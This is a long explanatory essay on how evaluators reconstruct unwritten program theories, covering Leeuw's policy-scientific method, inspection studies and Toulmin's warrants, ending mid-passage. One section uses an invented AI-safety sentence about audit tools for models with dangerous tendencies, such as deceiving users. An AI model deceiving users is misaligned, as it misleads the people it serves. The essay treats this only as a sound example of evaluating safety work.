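# Reconstructing Unwritten Program Theories from Documents, Interviews and Practice

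## What a program theory is and why it often goes unwritten

A program theory is the set of causal beliefs that explains why a program's activities should lead to its goals. A school that serves breakfast before lessons, hoping to improve marks, has a program theory even if nobody has written it down. Somebody believes that breakfast will change something about the children or the start of the day, and that this change will show in the children's work. Program evaluators, the researchers whom governments and charities pay to find out whether programs work, use the term for laws and public policies as well as services. Research teams and funders also have program theories, called theories of impact, about how their work will change the world for the better.

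Such beliefs can be wrong. Pawson and Tilley (2004), in *Realist Evaluation*, describe programs as "theories incarnate", guesses about social improvement that policymakers form and staff put into practice. Astbury and Leeuw (2010) point out in *Unpacking Black Boxes* that a program with a faulty theory will not bring about the change its designers want, however well people carry it out. To check the theory, people first need to know what it is, but often no one has written it down.

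The European Commission's *Theory-Based Evaluation*, a guide based on material by the Dutch sociologist and evaluator Frans Leeuw, gives an example. Leontien van der Knaap, Leeuw and two colleagues reviewed 48 studies of 36 measures to prevent violence, most of them in schools. The publications often contained no explicit theory, so the reviewers had to infer one. When a study measured attitudes and knowledge, for instance, they reasoned that the program's designers must have expected a change in attitudes to change behaviour.

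### Activities and mechanisms

The reviewers were looking for the mechanism, which is the process, usually in people's beliefs, incentives or choices, that makes an activity have an effect. Evaluators often confuse it with the activity itself. Carol Weiss, one of the founders of the field, located the mechanism in "the response that the activities generate" (quoted in Astbury and Leeuw).

The breakfast club's activity is serving breakfast, and Pawson and Tilley list six ways it might help. The food may make children more attentive. The club may gather them in one place during the chaotic half hour when they would otherwise loiter or misbehave, or give them time to gossip and use up energy before the bell. It may show a friendlier side of the school to children who don't enjoy books, give teachers a chance to spot trouble early, or get parents and staff talking. Pawson and Tilley add ways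 it could backfire, for example if children use the club to plan the day's mischief, or if the wrong menu keeps some families away.

Anyone running the club needs to know which of these explanations is right. If the food itself improves marks, children who already eat well at home should gain little, and a cheaper menu could stop the program from working. If the benefit comes from having the children indoors and supervised, the menu hardly matters and a games room might do as well. A plan that reads "serve breakfast, improve marks" fits all of these explanations, so it doesn't help staff decide what to protect when the budget shrinks.

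### What a diagram can leave out

Evaluators call a plain sequence of resources, activities and results a program logic. It is useful for keeping track of a program, but people regularly mistake it for a theory. One example is Business Link, a public network that advised small firms in England. *Broader or deeper?* (Mole, Hart and colleagues, 2011) describes how a reorganisation in 1999 left the network with 45 local operators, which gave simple information to many firms and intensive, face-to-face assistance to a few. The hope was that better-advised owners would manage better, which would raise productivity and create jobs.

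Kevin Mole and his team evaluated Business Link in 2007 and drew its theory as a chart with causal arrows. In *Theory based evaluation seminar*, the slides for a course he taught in Athens, Leeuw (2017) presented Business Link as "a (not too good!) example" and asked the audience what was missing. The evaluators had hypotheses about management skills and firms' chances of finding advice, but according to the European Commission guide, they paid no attention to how the program connects to its goals of productivity and job creation.

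Suppose an adviser teaches the owner of a print shop to keep better accounts. The owner might discover a profitable line of work and hire someone to do it, or discover that two people can do the work of three and cut staff. Cutting staff would raise productivity but lower employment, and an arrow from "better management" to "growth" doesn't show that conflict. The theory would need to explain what owners do differently after taking advice, and why that should lead them to expand.

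The criticism is somewhat too harsh on the evaluators, who did test the link to jobs. In *Assessing the effectiveness of business support services in England*, Mole's team derived four propositions from the program theory and tested them on a survey of over 3,000 small firms. Intensive assistance had a positive and significant effect on employment growth, even after the team allowed for differences between the firms that received it and those that did not. Lighter assistance had no significant effect on growth. But these results don't show how the assistance worked, and without knowing that, it is hard to tell whether another scheme would have the same effect. Research on similar programs helps only a little. The What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth's *Evidence Review* (2014) covers 23 evaluations of business advice, of which 17 found a positive effect on at least one business outcome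 and four found no significant effect. A positive effect on one outcome could mean only that firms sold more, without hiring anybody.

According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *What is (good) program theory in international development?*, the Bank's analytical research is weakly connected to its operations, so program design in many areas still relies on theories of this kind, which explain little.

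### What people say and what they do

According to Mole and colleagues, the money each Business Link operator received depended mostly on its "market penetration", the share of local firms it reached, and on how satisfied its clients were. Officials also tried to measure the effect on economic output but found this difficult. Someone who saw only the funding rules might conclude that Business Link's job was to reach as many firms as possible and satisfy them, and miss the official aim of making them more productive.

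Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, two theorists of organisational learning, named this difference in the 1970s. An espoused theory is the one people give when asked to explain what they do, and a theory-in-use is the one their behaviour implies. The two can coincide, and a gap between them need not mean that anyone is lying. Behaviour is also easy to misread. The officials behind Business Link may have rewarded reach and satisfaction because they could count them, while believing that productivity was what mattered.

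### Why the theory stays unwritten

Sometimes a belief stays unwritten because it seems too obvious to mention. A teacher who runs a breakfast club may see no need to explain that hungry children cannot concentrate. Yet this belief is the argument's warrant, the often unstated assumption that connects a reason ("we feed them") to a conclusion ("they will learn more"). It also identifies which of Pawson and Tilley's six mechanisms the teacher has in mind. The European Commission guide warns that the core theory can fail to come up even in an interview because it seems obvious, and that practitioners may need some persuading to spell it out.

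Other beliefs are tacit, and people act on them without being able to state them readily. Pawson and Tilley give an example from the American laws that require the authorities to tell residents when a released sex offender moves in nearby. To decide how far the notices should go, some authorities use a fixed number of blocks and others judge by eye from a map. One official said his county looked at how far the offender had to travel to buy cigarettes. That rule of thumb rests on a theory, presumably that the danger extends as far as a person's daily errands, but an outsider has to supply it.

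Program theories also go unwritten because people disagree about them. Policymakers, staff and participants each see a different part of a program, and Pawson and Tilley observe that their visions of it rarely coincide fully. A head teacher might support the breakfast club to improve punctuality, while a health official supports it to improve nutrition. Writing down a single theory would force them to choose, or at least to notice that they differ. Vague wording lets people who want the same measure for different reasons all vote for it, as long as nobody asks which reason is the official one. It also makes the program's aims easier to meet. The European Commission guide lists ambiguity in political language among the obstacles to recovering a theory.

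Owen Cotton-Barratt started the Research Scholars Programme, a scheme for early-career researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Answering questions about it online, he later said that he began with an implicit theory of change "in my head". Part of it was little more than confidence that there was something valuable to do in roughly this area and that trying would show what. He shared the parts he could put into words. As other people took on major roles, they developed implicit theories of their own, and the group made some room to compare them. He expected an explicit, shared version to make more sense as the programme matured.

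Cotton-Barratt also defended the delay. He granted that an explicit theory helps colleagues coordinate and lets critics find mistakes, but the best version a person can write may be "dumber than your real internal sense of it". If the founder keeps following that internal sense, publishing the written version misleads people about what guides the program. This is a reasonable worry, and it describes how an espoused theory comes to differ from a theory-in-use. But it can also serve as an excuse that is hard to challenge, because nobody else can inspect the internal sense to check whether it is better than the written version. Cotton-Barratt seems to have recognized this risk, since he said that the disadvantages of being explicit resonated with him emotionally and might pull him too far towards leaving things implicit.

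### How evaluators came to reconstruct theories

Evaluators have worried about missing theories for more than half a century. Astbury and Leeuw trace the concern to Edward Suchman, whose 1967 book *Evaluative Research* urged evaluators to open the "black box" between a program and its effects. Weiss took up the theme from 1972 and later popularised the phrase "theory of change". Joseph Wholey made the program's underlying model part of a preliminary check on whether a full evaluation was feasible. Huey-Tsyh Chen, at first with Peter Rossi, developed a general approach that he set out in *Theory-Driven Evaluations* (1990). In the Netherlands, scholars studied the assumptions behind government policy under the name "policy theory". Leeuw examined the theories behind population policy in his 1983 doctoral thesis, and in 1984 Andries Hoogerwerf published an article whose title translates as "Policy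 is based on assumptions".

Leeuw's 2003 paper *Reconstructing Program Theories* brings together three approaches. The policy-scientific approach uses documents and interviews to reconstruct the argument for a program, including its unstated warrants. In strategic assessment, groups with opposing views make their assumptions explicit and debate them. Elicitation uses interviews and observation of decision-making to uncover the mental maps that guide an organisation's members. With any of these approaches, the result is often a causal map, a diagram with arrows from each claimed cause to its effect. Which approach suits a program depends on why its theory is unwritten. A close reading of the argument can expose a belief that everyone found too obvious to state, but it is less useful when the belief never made it into a document or when the documents hide a disagreement.

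Leeuw also warned that a mistaken reconstruction is dangerous. According to the European Commission guide, governments sometimes end programs that could have worked, or never start them, because an evaluator reconstructed the theory incorrectly.

### Faithful and plausible

A reconstructed theory can be unfaithful or implausible. It is unfaithful if it misstates what the program's people believed or acted on, and implausible if those beliefs are unlikely to be true, given logic and research. Evaluators usually test faithfulness with a participant check, showing the reconstruction to the people whose beliefs it describes and asking them to correct it. Their agreement is not evidence of plausibility, because people can recognise a belief as their own and still be mistaken.

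Ehren, Leeuw and Scheerens (2005), in *On the Impact of the Dutch Educational Supervision Act*, examined separately whether they had faithfully reconstructed the theory behind a school inspection law and whether that theory was plausible. They reconstructed it from official documents and put it to 14 people responsible for the original statements, including members of parliament and ministry staff. The interviews led to one change, the merging of two forms of inspection into one. The belief that parents would read the published inspection reports and act on them, pushing schools to improve, survived the interviews. The reconstruction was faithful on this point, but the belief was implausible in light of existing research, which showed that only 2 percent of parents used pupils' results as a criterion for choosing a school and that parents' suggestions did not usually lead to improvements.

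An account of how a program works can also be at least partly plausible but unfaithful to what the program's makers had in mind. Earlier research had found that teachers prepare and structure their lessons better when inspectors visit. An evaluator who wrote that inspection works because teachers prepare better for the visit would therefore have evidence for at least the first step. But Ehren and colleagues list this among the side effects that the law's theory left out, so the evaluator's account would not be the theory held by the people who made the law.

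Evaluators can make this second error unintentionally. Ehren and colleagues caution that legislation does not always rest on causal reasoning, so recasting its statements as causes and effects may distort what the lawmakers intended. Clients can also encourage the error. The European Commission guide describes policymakers who ask evaluators to "polish up" the assumptions behind a policy that rests on very little. An evaluator who does so credits a weak program with a respectable theory that nobody in it held.

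## Documents: Leeuw's policy-scientific approach

Leeuw's policy-scientific approach requires evaluators to show which sentence each belief in a program's theory came from, which makes the theory harder to embellish. The evaluator collects what officials wrote and said about the program, rewrites it as causal claims, fills in the missing links, and tests the result against logic and research. Official texts often leave the mechanism unclear, and Leeuw describes the work as "reading and hearing between the lines".

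### From sentences to propositions

Suppose a town council pays for breakfast clubs and has produced a budget proposal, a press release and the minutes of two meetings. An evaluator searches these texts for statements of the problem, the goal and the remedy. Statements about the remedy matter most because they give clues to why the council expects it to work. Ehren and colleagues list four wordings that often signal such a belief. A writer may call it evident that a measure will work, recommend it as the best response, present it as "the only way to solve this problem", or appeal to what an institution has learned over the years.

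The minutes might record a councillor saying that the only way to get these children through a maths lesson is to feed them first. The evaluator collects all such statements and links each mechanism to a goal. Here the mechanism seems to be that food helps children concentrate, and the goal, according to the press release, is better marks.

The evaluator then rewrites each statement in the form "if x, then y" or "the more x, the less y". The councillor's remark becomes "If children eat before lessons, they will concentrate better." This version states a cause and an effect, and a study could prove it wrong.

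The evaluator compares the propositions side by side to find gaps. In the council's papers, food leads to concentration and the clubs lead to better marks, but the papers leave out the link between concentration and better marks. The evaluator adds this warrant as another if-then proposition and draws a chart with an arrow for each link.

The evaluator then tests the theory against the two criteria in the European Commission guide, logical consistency and empirical content. A theory is consistent if its propositions don't contradict one another. Empirical content, in the guide's sense, is how well the theory, and especially its mechanisms, fits what social and behavioural scientists have found. Evaluators can collect new data to check this, but they can also use published reviews, so they can assess a program before it starts.

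### The theory behind a school inspection law

Ehren, Leeuw and Scheerens wanted to predict whether inspections under the Dutch Educational Supervision Act would improve schools. The Act, which took effect in January 2003, set out how the state should inspect them. At the time, 72 inspectors made 2,265 visits a year to primary schools. Each school had a half-day visit every year and a two-day visit every four years, or sooner if the short visit revealed problems. On the longer visits, inspectors watched lessons and interviewed staff, parents and pupils. Anyone could read their reports on the internet.

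They began with *Variety and Guarantee*, a 1999 memorandum in which the education minister sketched a new kind of inspection, and followed the debate until the Act appeared two and a half years later. Their sources included the minutes of both houses of parliament, the memorandum explaining the Act, and the Educational Council's advice to the government. Their paper has 43 notes citing the passages behind its claims.

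They preferred documents to interviews or group discussions partly because people tend to express themselves more consistently on paper. The explanatory memorandum and the minutes also help settle what the Act means if somebody challenges it in court.

The paper gives two examples of how the evaluators turned sentences into propositions. The easier one starts from a line in the Senate's minutes: "Compliance control will focus on ensuring a certain level of quality." They rewrote this to say that if inspectors check whether schools comply with the rules, schools will eventually reach a satisfactory level of quality.

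The other example combines three statements from the House of Representatives. The first is that inspectors should encourage schools to take responsibility for improving education. The second is that a school should have the main responsibility for monitoring and improving its own quality. The third is that the reward of lighter inspection will motivate schools to develop good quality assurance systems, meaning ways of checking their own work. The evaluators derived from these the single proposition that schools will develop such systems if inspectors visit less often and less intensively where a school has one and provides good education.

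Both translations are reasonable, but they add to the original statements. The sentence in the Senate described what inspectors would aim for, while the rewritten version predicts that they will succeed. In the second example, only the statement about rewards makes a causal claim. The others are about who ought to be responsible for quality, which a politician could believe without expecting any particular result. None of the three statements includes the condition that the school already provides good education. The evaluators may have found it elsewhere in the documents, but the example doesn't show where.

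Ehren and colleagues warn of this kind of distortion and credit Hoogerwerf with one remedy, allowing other kinds of relation into the reconstruction, such as the relation between a principle and a situation. "Schools should run their own affairs" could then remain a principle rather than become a forecast about test scores. The evaluators instead kept the causal form and asked the people involved whether the result was right.

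### The chain of assumptions

The documents gave inspection two purposes. It should guarantee a satisfactory education at every school, and it should encourage schools to improve by checking their own quality. The reconstructed theory had three main assumptions:

- If inspectors assess the quality of schools, schools will reach a satisfactory level and offer more added value.
- If inspectors use proportional inspection, which means lighter inspection for schools that check themselves reliably, schools will offer more added value.
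- If inspectors publish their findings in an accessible form, schools will offer more added value.

A school offers added value when it brings pupils to the level expected from their starting point, while few leave or repeat a year.

At this level of detail, the theory explains no more than "serve breakfast, improve marks". The evaluators therefore broke each assumption into smaller steps. For strong schools, the first one runs roughly as follows:

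1. If inspectors assess a school, they will use a framework that shows how much value the school adds and which standards it needs to meet to do so.
2. If the framework shows this, schools will find it realistic and relevant, because organisations that represent schools helped to develop it.
3. If schools find the framework realistic and relevant, they will give inspectors all the information they need.
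4. If inspectors have this information, they can tell schools about their strengths and weaknesses.
5. If schools receive this feedback, they will improve on their own.
6. If schools improve, they will offer more added value.

For weak schools, the theory differed from the fifth step on. Inspectors would explain how the school could improve, and they would come back more often.

Writing out the steps exposes assumptions that are easy to overlook. The third step assumes that schools will hand over evidence of their weaknesses, even though it contributes to critical reports that their neighbours can read. The evaluators point out that schools have no incentive to do this.

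Proportional inspection was expected to improve schools in two ways. The prospect of fewer visits would encourage schools to evaluate themselves, and inspectors could spend the time they saved on weak schools. Publishing inspection reports was also expected to work in two ways. Parents who read a disappointing report might press the school to improve, or they might choose a better school, and schools that noticed good schools were popular would try harder.

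The route through parents' choices requires three steps, which match a classification of mechanisms that the European Commission guide borrows from the sociologist James Coleman. A situational mechanism changes what people believe, want or can do, as when parents learn something new about a school from a published report. An action-formation mechanism leads from those beliefs and desires to a choice, as when parents decide to apply elsewhere. A transformational mechanism turns many individual choices into a larger effect, such as a fall in enrolment that worries the head teacher. If parents don't read the reports, or read them and still pick the nearest school, the later steps cannot happen.

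### The participant check

For the participant check, the evaluators asked the 14 politicians, officials and advisers behind the original texts whether each assumption fitted the intention of the Act and, if not, why. They kept this check separate from the reconstruction so they could report exactly which of their interpretations had been wrong.

The evaluators later merged the two forms of inspection, which were checking the legal requirements that schools must meet and assessing the quality standards that they need not meet. This made the reconstruction less tidy but more accurate, because the policy itself mixed compulsory and voluntary criteria. That mixture turned out to be one of the theory's inconsistencies, and keeping the two apart would have made the policy look clearer than it was.

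The 14 interviews produced a single correction, which may mean that the reconstruction was accurate or that the check was easy to pass. The interviewees were judging a version of their own public statements. They were asked about the intention of the Act, so they could agree that it was based on the expectation that parents would read inspection reports, even if they privately doubted that parents would. The evaluator could make the check stricter by including a few propositions he or she believes are wrong, to see whether anyone objects, and by asking the interviewees what is missing.

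### Would the law work?

Ehren and colleagues went on to ask whether the theory was consistent, complete and realistic.

They related its inconsistencies to Article 23 of the Dutch constitution, which protects freedom of education. As long as a school meets the legal requirements, the government has no formal responsibility for improving it. But the designers of the Act wanted inspectors to push schools beyond those requirements, and nobody had settled how far inspectors could go. A weak school might face an improvement plan that looked compulsory but was voluntary. The designers also wanted schools to develop quality norms that suited their own pupils, yet a school qualified for lighter inspection only if its system produced reliable information on the inspectors' indicators.

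The theory was incomplete because it didn't define "a satisfactory level of educational quality". Without a definition, inspectors would struggle to distinguish strong schools from weak ones, which they were supposed to treat differently. The evaluators didn't count inspectors' competence as a gap, because the law doesn't regulate it. That makes sense in a study of a law, but anyone evaluating whether inspection works would have to consider their competence.

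The evaluators compared the assumptions with earlier research to judge how realistic they were. Feedback improves a school only under certain conditions, for example if the staff find it clear and useful and are open to criticism. Schools that changed after an inspection mostly changed their management, their rules for pupils or their strategies for exams, and left their teaching methods alone. Some British studies found that pupils' achievement fell in the year of the inspection.

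The assumptions about parents did worst. Two percent of parents chose a school by its pupils' results, and these parents were mostly highly educated. For most parents, distance, cost and religion mattered more. When parents did suggest improvements, these were usually about things like timetables. Schools had little reason to listen, because parents don't pay for education and even weak schools could count on enough pupils. However, the 2 percent figure comes from a chapter on secondary schools, and the reconstruction is about primary schools. The figure also predates the Act, and the evaluators acknowledged that parents might take more interest once more of them used the internet to look up schools.

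The theory left out some likely side effects. Schools might train pupils for tests, send pupils to other schools if they were likely to do badly, or avoid new ideas that the inspectors' framework didn't reward.

These judgments concern the theory, and Ehren and colleagues stress that the way people carried out the law might correct its faults. Sensible assumptions may also be incompatible with one another. The European Commission guide describes how Frans Janssens and Inge de Wolf assessed "educational governance", a later Dutch policy that combined national standards, external inspection and a role for parents in supervising schools. They tested the main assumptions separately and then asked whether they were compatible. They found a flaw in the theory and a risk that the parties would have conflicting interests.

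### What official texts leave out

Ehren and colleagues acknowledge that official texts describe what people intend to do, and that informal assumptions may have more influence on how an organisation works. But they argue that the official theory is a useful starting point, because if inspection has no effect, researchers can check whether anyone carried it out as planned.

Officials also write documents to win support. A minister is most likely to write "the only way to solve this problem" when somebody else has proposed another way. The signal phrases therefore lead an evaluator to the most confident passages, which may not contain the beliefs that guided the decision. The consistency that makes documents attractive may also come from editing out disagreements. These problems matter less when the evaluator is studying a law, whose official justification has some authority of its own, than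 when the evaluator wants to know what the officials believed.

The laws behind a program can leave out much of its theory. In *Ofsted's role in promoting school improvement*, Jones and Tymms used the policy-scientific approach to reconstruct the theory behind inspections by Ofsted, the school inspectorate for England, between September 2009 and August 2011. They read two Acts of Parliament and four Ofsted documents and met senior staff. The Education Act 2005 gave Ofsted the job of keeping the government informed about schools, but no direct role in improving them. An Act of 2006 added the general purpose of "encouraging" improvement. Ofsted's own inspection framework went further and listed four ways in which inspection should help: setting expectations, confirming or challenging a school's view of itself, recommending priorities, and talking with the school's managers.

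Another mechanism was hard to find in any of the key documents, but it was clear from the first meeting with Ofsted staff. Parents use the published reports to choose schools, and because funding depends on pupil numbers, teachers can lose their jobs after a bad report. According to the staff, schools cared more about this than about the threat of closure, which affected only a few of them. A later meeting to validate the theory revealed the rewards for schools that inspectors judged outstanding. Such a school could apply for academy status, for example, and its head could apply to become a "national leader of education".

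The Dutch interviews changed one detail, while the English ones supplied whole mechanisms. But agreement is weak evidence that a theory is faithful when the people validating it come from the same small group that supplied parts of it. Jones and Tymms also caution that staff may differ about how Ofsted drives improvement.

Evaluators also cannot assume that the same activity has the same theory everywhere. Munoz and Ehren reconstructed the theories of the four school inspectorates in the United Kingdom and asked experts in each nation to validate the findings. All four inspectorates aim to improve schools. In England, inspectors are meant to stop bad practice from becoming entrenched, whereas the Scottish theory relies more on schools evaluating themselves and on people learning together.

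### Testing inspection theories in schools

The study of Ofsted was part of a European project that reconstructed the theories of several inspectorates and then tested them on schools. The conference paper *How Do School Inspections Aim to Further School Improvement?* describes the first stage, in which researchers built a common model from documents and interviews with inspectors.

Ehren, Gustafsson and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing effects and side effects of different school inspection systems across Europe*, drew on the theories of inspectorates in the Netherlands, England, Sweden, Ireland, the Czech Republic and the Austrian province of Styria. In their model, inspection improves schools by setting expectations, giving schools feedback to use, and prompting parents and other stakeholders to act. They tested this model with a survey of 2,239 school principals. After checking whether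 the questions measured the intended concepts, they used path modelling, a statistical method that estimates the strength of each link in a causal map. They then compared the different types of inspection.

The most effective systems combined regular visits with differentiated inspection, which varies with the school. They also assessed teaching and results, and published a report on each school. The improvements seemed to come through schools' self-evaluations and stakeholders' awareness of the reports. Principals under differentiated inspection reported that it narrowed the curriculum and discouraged teachers from experimenting, which is similar to the risks described in the 2005 analysis of the Dutch law.

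In *From inspection to quality*, another paper from the project, Gustafsson, Ehren and colleagues (2015) found that inspection works mainly indirectly, and that clear expectations lead schools to evaluate themselves more and to become better at improving. They also reported that the same expectations narrow the way teachers teach. *Does Accountability Pressure through School Inspections Promote School Improvement?* (Altrichter and Kemethofer, 2015), also from the project, used answers from about 2,300 principals in seven countries. Principals who felt more pressure reported more efforts to improve and more unintended consequences.

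The finding about stakeholders seems to conflict with the earlier verdict on the Dutch law, that publishing reports would achieve little because parents ignore them. Both could be right, because parents are not the only stakeholders. A head teacher who believes that parents read the reports may work harder even if hardly any do. The 2005 evaluation looked closely at how parents behave, but publication could work partly through what schools expect parents to do. A plausibility test can therefore reject a mechanism too quickly if it examines the wrong group's beliefs.

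The surveys don't settle the matter. They come from one project and overlap, so they don't confirm one another independently. They also record what principals believed about their own schools, and a principal who takes inspection seriously might both welcome clear expectations and report more improvement. Studies that follow schools over time are more informative. Ehren, Perryman and Shackleton, in *Setting expectations for good education*, used two years of Dutch survey data and again identified expectations as a driver of improvement. Ehren and Shackleton (2016), in *Mechanisms of Change in Dutch Inspected Schools*, followed both principals and teachers and found only a limited effect on conditions in schools and classrooms. The evidence that inspection affects what principals do is therefore stronger than the evidence that what they do improves teaching.

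### A campaign against cocaine swallowing

Evaluators can also test a program's theory before anyone funds the program. In the early 2000s, criminal gangs paid young, poor men several thousand euros to swallow small balls of cocaine and fly from the Dutch Antilles to Amsterdam. The Dutch government reduced the traffic by checking nearly every passenger from certain regions, but the checks were expensive. Officials wondered whether a campaign of leaflets and media warnings could reduce smuggling for less money. The campaign would frighten potential smugglers with the medical dangers and the likelihood of arrest.

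Written as propositions, the theory is that if these men learn about the dangers, they will be afraid; if they are afraid, they will refuse to fly; and if enough of them refuse, less cocaine will reach the Netherlands. According to the European Commission guide, the criminologist Edwin Kruisbergen judged whether this was plausible by gathering evaluations of fear-based health campaigns, on subjects such as smoking and dangerous drinking, and identifying the mechanisms and conditions behind the successful campaigns. The next step was to compare these with what researchers knew about the Antilles and the men who swallowed cocaine.

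The two situations were very different, and crucial conditions for success were missing. Kruisbergen concluded that the campaign had a small to very small chance of preventing smuggling. The guide doesn't list the missing conditions, but one obvious difference is that a frightened smoker saves money by quitting, while a poor man who turns down the flight gives up several thousand euros. The last proposition is doubtful even if the campaign frightens most of its audience, because the gangs only need to find the few who will still go.

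Kruisbergen could use research on smoking because campaigns on different subjects can rely on the same mechanism. Ray Pawson had similarly compared six subsidies, for things as different as fire alarms, help for ex-offenders and free city bikes. He listed nine features of their context that contributed to success or failure, and the European Commission guide suggests judging a new subsidy against that list. Such comparisons save time and money, but they depend on the evaluator's judgment about which differences matter.

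Kruisbergen's conclusion was a forecast, and later research on similar campaigns gives it some indirect support. Trimbos-instituut's *Lokale drugscampagnes* (2025), a factsheet from the Dutch institute for research on mental health and addiction, reports that campaigns about drug use can work in some cases, but that the effects are small. Some studies found no effect or an unwanted one. This evidence concerns potential drug users, and smugglers may respond differently. Kruisbergen and de Jonge's *Voorkomen is beter dan genezen…, toch?* is closer to the original question because it examines Dutch information campaigns against organised crime. They found several of the underlying assumptions fundamentally flawed and warned that some of the campaigns might do harm.

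## Arguments: supplying the unstated because

One official might believe that frightened men will refuse to smuggle cocaine because fear overrides every other motive. Another might believe that the men will weigh the danger against the money and decide the trip isn't worth it. Both could write in a memo that a warning will deter smugglers, but they would disagree about what happens if the gangs double the fee. An evaluator who has only the memo must supply the "because" that connects fear to refusal, and more than one explanation is consistent with the memo.

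Leeuw's method for this step goes back to the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose book *The Uses of Argument* appeared in 1958.

### Toulmin's model

Toulmin imagined a speaker who makes an assertion and a listener who challenges it. In his best-known example, the speaker asserts that a man called Harry is a British subject. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, explains the six elements of the argument that follows:

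- **Claim:** the assertion that the speaker has to justify. Harry is a British subject.
- **Data:** the facts the speaker has to go on. Harry was born in Bermuda.
- **Warrant:** the general rule that permits the step from the data to the claim. A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject.
- **Backing:** the grounds for accepting the warrant. In this case, they are the nationality laws of the time.
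- **Qualifier:** the strength of the conclusion. Harry is *presumably* a British subject.
- **Rebuttal:** the circumstances in which the warrant doesn't apply. Harry's parents may be foreigners, or he may have become an American.

The warrant covers everyone born in Bermuda. Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, stresses that it is a rule for drawing conclusions, not another fact about Harry. Different warrants need different backing. A statute can back the rule about people born in Bermuda, but the rule that children concentrate better after breakfast needs studies of children.

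Around 1980, the management scholars Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff applied the model to strategy and policy. They reasoned that a plan depends on assumptions about its stakeholders, the people who can affect it or are affected by it. They treated each assumption as a claim and looked for its data and warrant. When nobody had stated the warrant, they worked backwards from the claim to a rule that would support it. Ehren and colleagues cite Toulmin, as well as Mason and Mitroff, for the idea of a warrant in Leeuw's approach.

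The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group uses warrants to distinguish levels of program theory. At the simplest level, a theory about paying farmers to protect the environment is that payments lead them to change how they use their land. The next level adds a reason, such as that the payment makes up for a smaller harvest.

### Past and future performance

In Leeuw's example, which the European Commission guide repeats, someone notes that an organisation's performance has not improved in the past five years and concludes that it will not improve next year either. The unstated warrant is that past performance is the best predictor of future performance.

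The example stops there, but Toulmin's other elements help to test the argument. The backing could be records showing how often organisations improve after five years without progress. A new director or a much larger budget could be a rebuttal. The conclusion also needs a qualifier, because the best predictor available may still be a poor one. If a third of stagnant organisations improve in any given year, a forecast based on past performance would be wrong one time in three.

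The speaker may also have had a different warrant in mind. Perhaps the managers block every reform, or the staff have seen so many reforms fail that they no longer try. Both beliefs lead to the same forecast, but replacing the managers makes sense only if the first is true. Leeuw's warrant fits both because it describes a regularity without giving a mechanism. An evaluator can therefore complete an argument without learning why the speaker expects the program to succeed or fail.

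### A sentence about AI safety

The following sentence is invented, but a team that works on AI safety might put something like it on its website: "We build tools for reading model internals so that developers can audit models before release." The internals are the numerical processes inside an AI model, and an audit is a check for dangerous tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive users. An evaluator could break the sentence into these links:

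1. If the team builds the tools, developers will use them to audit models before release.
2. If developers audit a model with the tools, they will find its dangerous tendencies.
3. If developers find a dangerous tendency, they will fix the model or hold it back.
4. If developers fix or hold back dangerous models, AI will do less harm.

Only the first link comes from the sentence, and the evaluator has already strengthened it by assuming that developers will audit models, when the team wrote only that they *can*. The other links are guesses about why an audit would be worth having. Each link needs a warrant, and the table lists two candidates for each middle link.

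| Link | Strong warrant | Weak warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Audits find dangerous tendencies | Every dangerous tendency leaves a trace inside the model that the tools can read. | Some dangerous tendencies that other tests miss leave a trace that the tools can read. |
| Developers act on what they find | Developers never release a model that they know to be dangerous. | Developers who are unsure about a release will sometimes delay it if they have specific evidence of danger. |

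The strong warrants justify the links as written, but one counterexample would refute either of them. The weak warrants are easier to believe, but they justify only a weaker chain, in which audits find some dangers and developers act on some of the findings. An evaluator who supplies a weak warrant must therefore also qualify the conclusion.

The choice also affects what the developer should do when an audit finds nothing. If every dangerous tendency leaves a readable trace, that result is good evidence that the model is safe. If only some do, the developer still needs other tests.

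Warrants can differ in mechanism as well as strength. A company might hold back a dangerous model because its engineers don't want to hurt anyone or because its lawyers fear a lawsuit. The engineers would welcome a tool that reveals hidden dangers, but the lawyers might prefer not to have it, since a written finding of danger could help the other side in court. Both warrants support the link from finding a danger to acting on it, but the second casts doubt on the earlier assumption that developers will use the tools at all.

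### Why so many warrants fit

The same difficulty arises outside safety research. Hitchcock discusses the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. The warrant might be that anything no more dangerous than alcohol should be legal, that anything no more dangerous than some other legal thing should be legal, or even that the less dangerous of two things should have whatever social status the other has. The argument works with any of these.

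Logic alone cannot narrow the choice of unstated premise. Let P stand for an argument's stated premises and C for its conclusion. Adding the premise "if P, then C" makes the argument valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. So does adding any other statement that implies "if P, then C", and there are infinitely many of these. Jacquette (1996), in *Charity and the Reiteration Problem for Enthymemes*, shows how little validity proves by making "Roses are red, therefore violets are blue" valid with the added premise that if roses are red, then violets are blue.

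Hitchcock concludes that it is a mistake to ask which warrant an argument really assumes, because the question presupposes that there is only one. He would instead ask whether any of the possible warrants is well established. Finding a candidate is usually easy. He had no difficulty identifying a suitable warrant for 49 of 50 arguments sampled at random from books in a university library.

His question is the right one for an evaluator who wants to know whether a program could work. If there is good evidence that fear of lawsuits makes companies hold back dangerous models, that link is plausible whether or not the safety team ever thought of it. But a faithful reconstruction also has to identify the warrant the team's members believe, because it will guide how they design their tools, choose their partners and interpret their results.

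### Choosing the weakest warrant that explains the step

One common rule is to add the weakest premise that suffices, so as not to attribute more to the speaker than necessary. Taken literally, this leads back to "if P, then C", which the Dutch argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst call the "logical minimum". *Hidden Premises, Hidden Treasures?* (Gerlofs, 2010) discusses their example, "Angie is nosy, since she is a real woman." The logical minimum here is "If Angie is a real woman, then Angie is nosy." Van Eemeren and Grootendorst consider this superfluous, because anyone who offers the argument obviously believes that the conclusion follows. They replace it with the "pragmatic optimum", "Real women are nosy", which adds something new that a listener can dispute.

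For the safety team, the logical minimum of the second link is "If developers audit this model with our tools, they will find its dangerous tendencies," which only repeats the link. The evaluator needs a general statement about what the tools can detect, but one no more general than the link requires.

An analyst who supplies a missing premise can generalise too far, as Govier shows in *The Problem of Missing Premises*. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that hardly anyone would be shocked by a policy of sterilising women after their twentieth child, so the limit could be lowered until it controlled population growth. An analyst could fill the gap with the principle that whatever is permissible in an extreme case is also permissible in a less extreme but socially important one. That principle is much easier to attack than Hardin's own argument, and it is doubtful that he was committed to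 it.

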